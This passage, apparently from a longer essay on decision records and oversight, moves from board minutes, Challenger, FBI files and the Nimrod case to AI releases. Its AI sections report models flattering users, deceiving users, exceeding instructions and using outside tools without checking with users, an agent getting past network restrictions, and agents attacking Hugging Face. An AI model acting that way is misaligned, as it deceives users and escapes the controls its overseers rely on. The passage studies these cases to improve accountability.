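Those numbers understate the directors' involvement. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%, such as revising the terms of a lease before approving it. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's view in a vote. This supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' preference for counting the decisions that change after a challenge, because a count of refusals would miss most of what these boards did.

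A vote can also count as agreement when the directors have backed down. Two of the boards each thought that its chief executive's budget needed large cuts. One insisted and made him write a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the interference as verging on a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures.

The directors' power to refuse depended on what management showed them. Management offered more than one option in only 1% of cases. One chief executive chose a major strategic partner himself and presented the choice to the board as an update, so the directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. As his company's operating figures got worse, another chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. Ward's question about a third option looks more valuable given that few of these boards were ever offered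 one.

The study has no comparison group of boards without minutes, so it can't show whether the record made directors bolder or more timid. The companies were also unusual. The state wholly owned nine of the eleven, ministers appointed the directors, and reappointment didn't depend on how well they or the company performed. Directors earned $185 to $350 per meeting, so they had little money at stake in stopping a bad proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reply that the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and make-up, and that interviews with directors elsewhere had found similar deference.

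A low refusal rate may be a sign of influence, if executives drop proposals that they expect the board to reject. The minutes can't show whether this happened, because they don't cover conversations outside the boardroom. Also, few of the decisions involved physical danger. Still, the study shows that a board can keep detailed minutes and very rarely refuse a proposal, so a developer shouldn't expect minutes alone to make its board hold executives back.

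### The signed page before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and cold made the rubber stiff. The engineers didn't want to fly with the seals below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

NASA managers attacked this advice over the phone. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed a single page and faxed it.

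The page met several of the usual requirements for a good record. It had a named owner and technical reasons, and Kilminster wrote it before the launch. He even noted that the seals would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight. But he didn't mention that Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching, or that some of them still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

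The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had advised against the launch and still opposed it. They also didn't know that a manager had placed a formal launch constraint on the O-rings the year before and then waived it for six flights in a row, even though this warning was in the written system.

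Kilminster must have known that investigators would read his page if the shuttle was lost, so q was close to 1 in the case that mattered, but he still signed it. His signature may even have made the launch easier, because Hardy had required the contractor's agreement and the page provided it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, because flight after flight had returned with it and without disaster. On her account, they weren't knowingly gambling and largely followed their own procedures on the night. If she is right, heavier penalties would have achieved little. A line on the fax reading "our engineers still advise against this" might have done more, because it would have given the officials above Hardy a reason to ask questions.

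### Accuracy files that few outsiders checked

When the FBI wants to spy on someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, it applies to a secret court that normally hears only the government's side. Since 2001, agents have had to keep a "Woods file" for each application, with a document to support every factual statement. An agent and a supervisor sign to confirm that they have checked it.

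In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Horowitz then sampled 29 other applications to see whether the problem was wider. The FBI couldn't find the Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all had apparent errors or facts without proper support, averaging about 20 per application.

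The government later reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and considered four of them material. It also found support elsewhere for many statements that weren't documented in the files. So the applications were probably more accurate than they appeared from the files, but agents had been signing for checks they hadn't done properly.

Horowitz's final audit, in September 2021, found that Woods files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications. The FBI and Justice Department lawyers had been doing their own reviews for years and had recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications they examined. The FBI didn't use these results to look for patterns. It also told field offices in advance which applications would be reviewed, giving staff time to find any missing documents.

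All three terms on the left of the model were therefore small. An unexpected reader was unlikely, the target of the surveillance almost never saw the application, and an agent with a poor file could usually correct it. Horowitz's audits made an independent reader more likely, and the FBI responded with new forms, training and more checks of its own.

Even a perfect Woods file would have missed part of the problem in the Page case. The procedure tested whether each statement had support, but some of the worst failures were agents' omissions. In entry 31, "3 of 40 attempts" would pass such a check because Reyes has the test log, even if the entry didn't mention that her team had tested version 2.3.

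### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, compiled a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009 and thought a competent one would have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it presented the work as finished.

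The ministry had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, to check the case, but QinetiQ supported approving it without having read BAE's reports.

The safety case did some harm, because its existence reassured people who might otherwise have looked at the pipe. This is the last row of the table above. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name after the crash, but none of them seems to have feared such criticism beforehand, when it might have helped. He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft.

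These three cases can't show how often a record fails, and neither can the scandals over missing records, because nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that a manager quietly cancelled to avoid signing for it.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive ideas. A week later the company posted *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the few public accounts of how a developer weighed an internal doubt before a release.

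Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers' doubts had reached the people deciding, so the lack of a rule for acting on them explains the launch better than a lost objection does. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and invented facts served mainly to track progress, and no pre-release test measured flattery. The testers' doubts therefore had no formal weight against encouraging numbers.

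A more specific record might still have helped. OpenAI doesn't say who decided or whether the testers put their doubts in writing. If a tester had written down a probability that users would complain about the model's tone within a week, the people deciding would have had something more definite to weigh than a feeling.

The company reversed the decision after seeing how the model behaved with real users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It credits both its own monitoring and feedback from users, many of whom were mocking the model in public. The original decision may have felt safe because it could be reversed so quickly. L has a low upper limit when a company can undo an update in a day,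 but not when customers have already copied attack code.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. The written account didn't prevent the decision it described, but it came with this new rule for later ones.

### Warnings by email

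Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives in writing that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the employees' warnings and reported on them in September 2026.

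OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His reply, as reported, doesn't specifically address the two emails. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, not the messages. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

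If the report is accurate, these emails contained much of what a decision record should have: an objection, a date, and an answer with a reason. They were better evidence than most minutes. But the answer didn't address the objection, and nobody outside the chain of command had to read either one. When the executives replied, there was little chance that an independent reader would see the emails. That chance rose only after the attack, when a journalist obtained them.

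A rule that covered testing might have made a difference. The employees were worried about what could happen then, before any group met to approve a launch, so a rule about releases probably would not have helped. OpenAI has since called for safety documents before training runs continue, which would cover the period that concerned them.

It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and the same executives may have received many other warnings that came to nothing. But an outside reader in the spring could have asked, without hindsight, whether a release schedule is an adequate answer to a warning about monitoring.

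### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

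*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its instructions without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but also turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations, and describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

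Without the test results, there would have been nothing to act on. But they can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger, though, because it included measured results as well as impressions.

A rule may have contributed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and deception was one of the main problems here. Jain's mention of a "bar" suggests a standard, but Jain didn't refer to that promise in the statement or say where the bar was or when OpenAI set it.

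Outside pressure was intense. In the days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed US government websites, and it had paused much of its work on its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had agreed. Another model that misled its users would have been very embarrassing, so L was unusually high that month. G may also have been lower than usual, because the company could keep offering the previous version.

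Bad results probably gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and the events of the summer made stopping easier to justify. The public evidence can't show how much each contributed, but a dated decision record might. If OpenAI set its standard before July and the model failed to meet it, the standard deserves much of the credit for the decision to stop. If OpenAI set it in late September, a similar model might be approved in a quieter year.

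### Changing the rule

Decision-makers can also reduce the chance that a reader finds fault by changing the standard the reader applies. Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that pledge in February 2026.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, even though it restrains them. They can't change it alone, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but any loosening starts with their proposal.

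The company's main reason was competition. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one company stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this situation hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

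Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. The danger levels that were supposed to trigger stronger safeguards had turned out to be hard to detect. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

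It also thought that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly. The company could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Semafor quotes one board member describing the old approach as tying themselves "to the mast".

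The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first applied only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the same danger levels without equivalent protection. The pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because that could force an expensive pause. Marsh would have the same incentive if a fourth successful attack in 40 obliged her to stop.

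Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the accompanying new reports. They still prefer the weaker promise to one the company wouldn't have kept. That is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A pledge to pause is easy to keep until a company badly wants to continue, and Anthropic gave this one up before that point, so nobody will know whether the company would have kept it.

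The new policy keeps some limits. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has that lead. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. The board and the trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

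The company announced the change, explained it and recorded it in a changelog, so outsiders could criticise it in detail. This made the company answerable for the change but gave outsiders no power to prevent it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so a record of a release should state which version applied on the release date. A company could go further and delay any loosening of its rules until after its next major release. Marsh could then still relax a rule she thought was mistaken, but she couldn't do so to get that release out.

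### Does the person deciding understand the document?

An executive can sign an excellent safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) argued that this is becoming a bigger problem. A good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but pressure to work faster now leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can write a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

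AI tools could make a convincing safety case much weaker evidence that a team understands its system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all teams understand their system. If 90% of those teams can produce a convincing safety case and only 10% of the others can, a reader who sees one should be 90% sure that the team understands. If AI tools allow 80% of the others to produce one too, the reader should be only about 53% sure, compared with 50% before reading it.

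Barrett and colleagues propose that the person deciding also complete a Personal Understanding Statement. Its central claim is that she understands enough to make this particular decision, and she has to support that claim for four things:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system itself and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the reasons for considering this decision rather than some alternative

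The last item matters because someone can answer the wrong question well. Marsh could have understood the filter perfectly and still considered only a Friday release or a two-week delay.

For each of the four, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and describe how it might need revising. She doesn't have to master every detail, and can rely on an expert if she labels that part as trust and explains why it is justified. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. If it does, she must learn it, find good grounds to rely on somebody else, or not decide.

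The proposed tests are meant to be harder to pass by skimming. In one, she defends the safety case without help from an AI tool. In another, she has to find the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-written reasoning. The statement also has a place to record any unease she can't yet explain, which could have helped GPT-4o's testers. She must investigate that unease and either resolve it or turn it into a specific objection.

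A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks, with help from a research leader and the method's developer. They imagined a robot maker whose chief executive wanted an AI coding agent to write software for machines that work alongside people. Team members played the safety experts and the person deciding. They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of the model, and found that it didn't suit an outside customer with much lower tolerance for harm. They ended up changing the imaginary company's decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

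Writing the statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case. That is encouraging, but they never took the tests they had designed. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a system from one whose staff have coached her, or whether executives who pass make better decisions. The team was also assessing a method it had helped to develop, on a case with no real product, evidence or launch date.

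Barrett and colleagues leave open what to do about long chains of trust. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each link may look reasonable to the person above it. The Ministry of Defence relied on QinetiQ in a similar way, and one question about what BAE's reports contained would have exposed the problem.

Marsh couldn't spend 12 weeks on this, but a short version would fit into Thursday afternoon. Reyes could ask her what the filter does with a new attack, what she expects to change if version 2.4 writes better code than version 2.3, and which result would make her cancel. Marsh would answer without notes or an AI tool, and Ward would write her answers into the entry. Good answers wouldn't oblige her to wait, because she could understand the danger and still want to launch on Friday.
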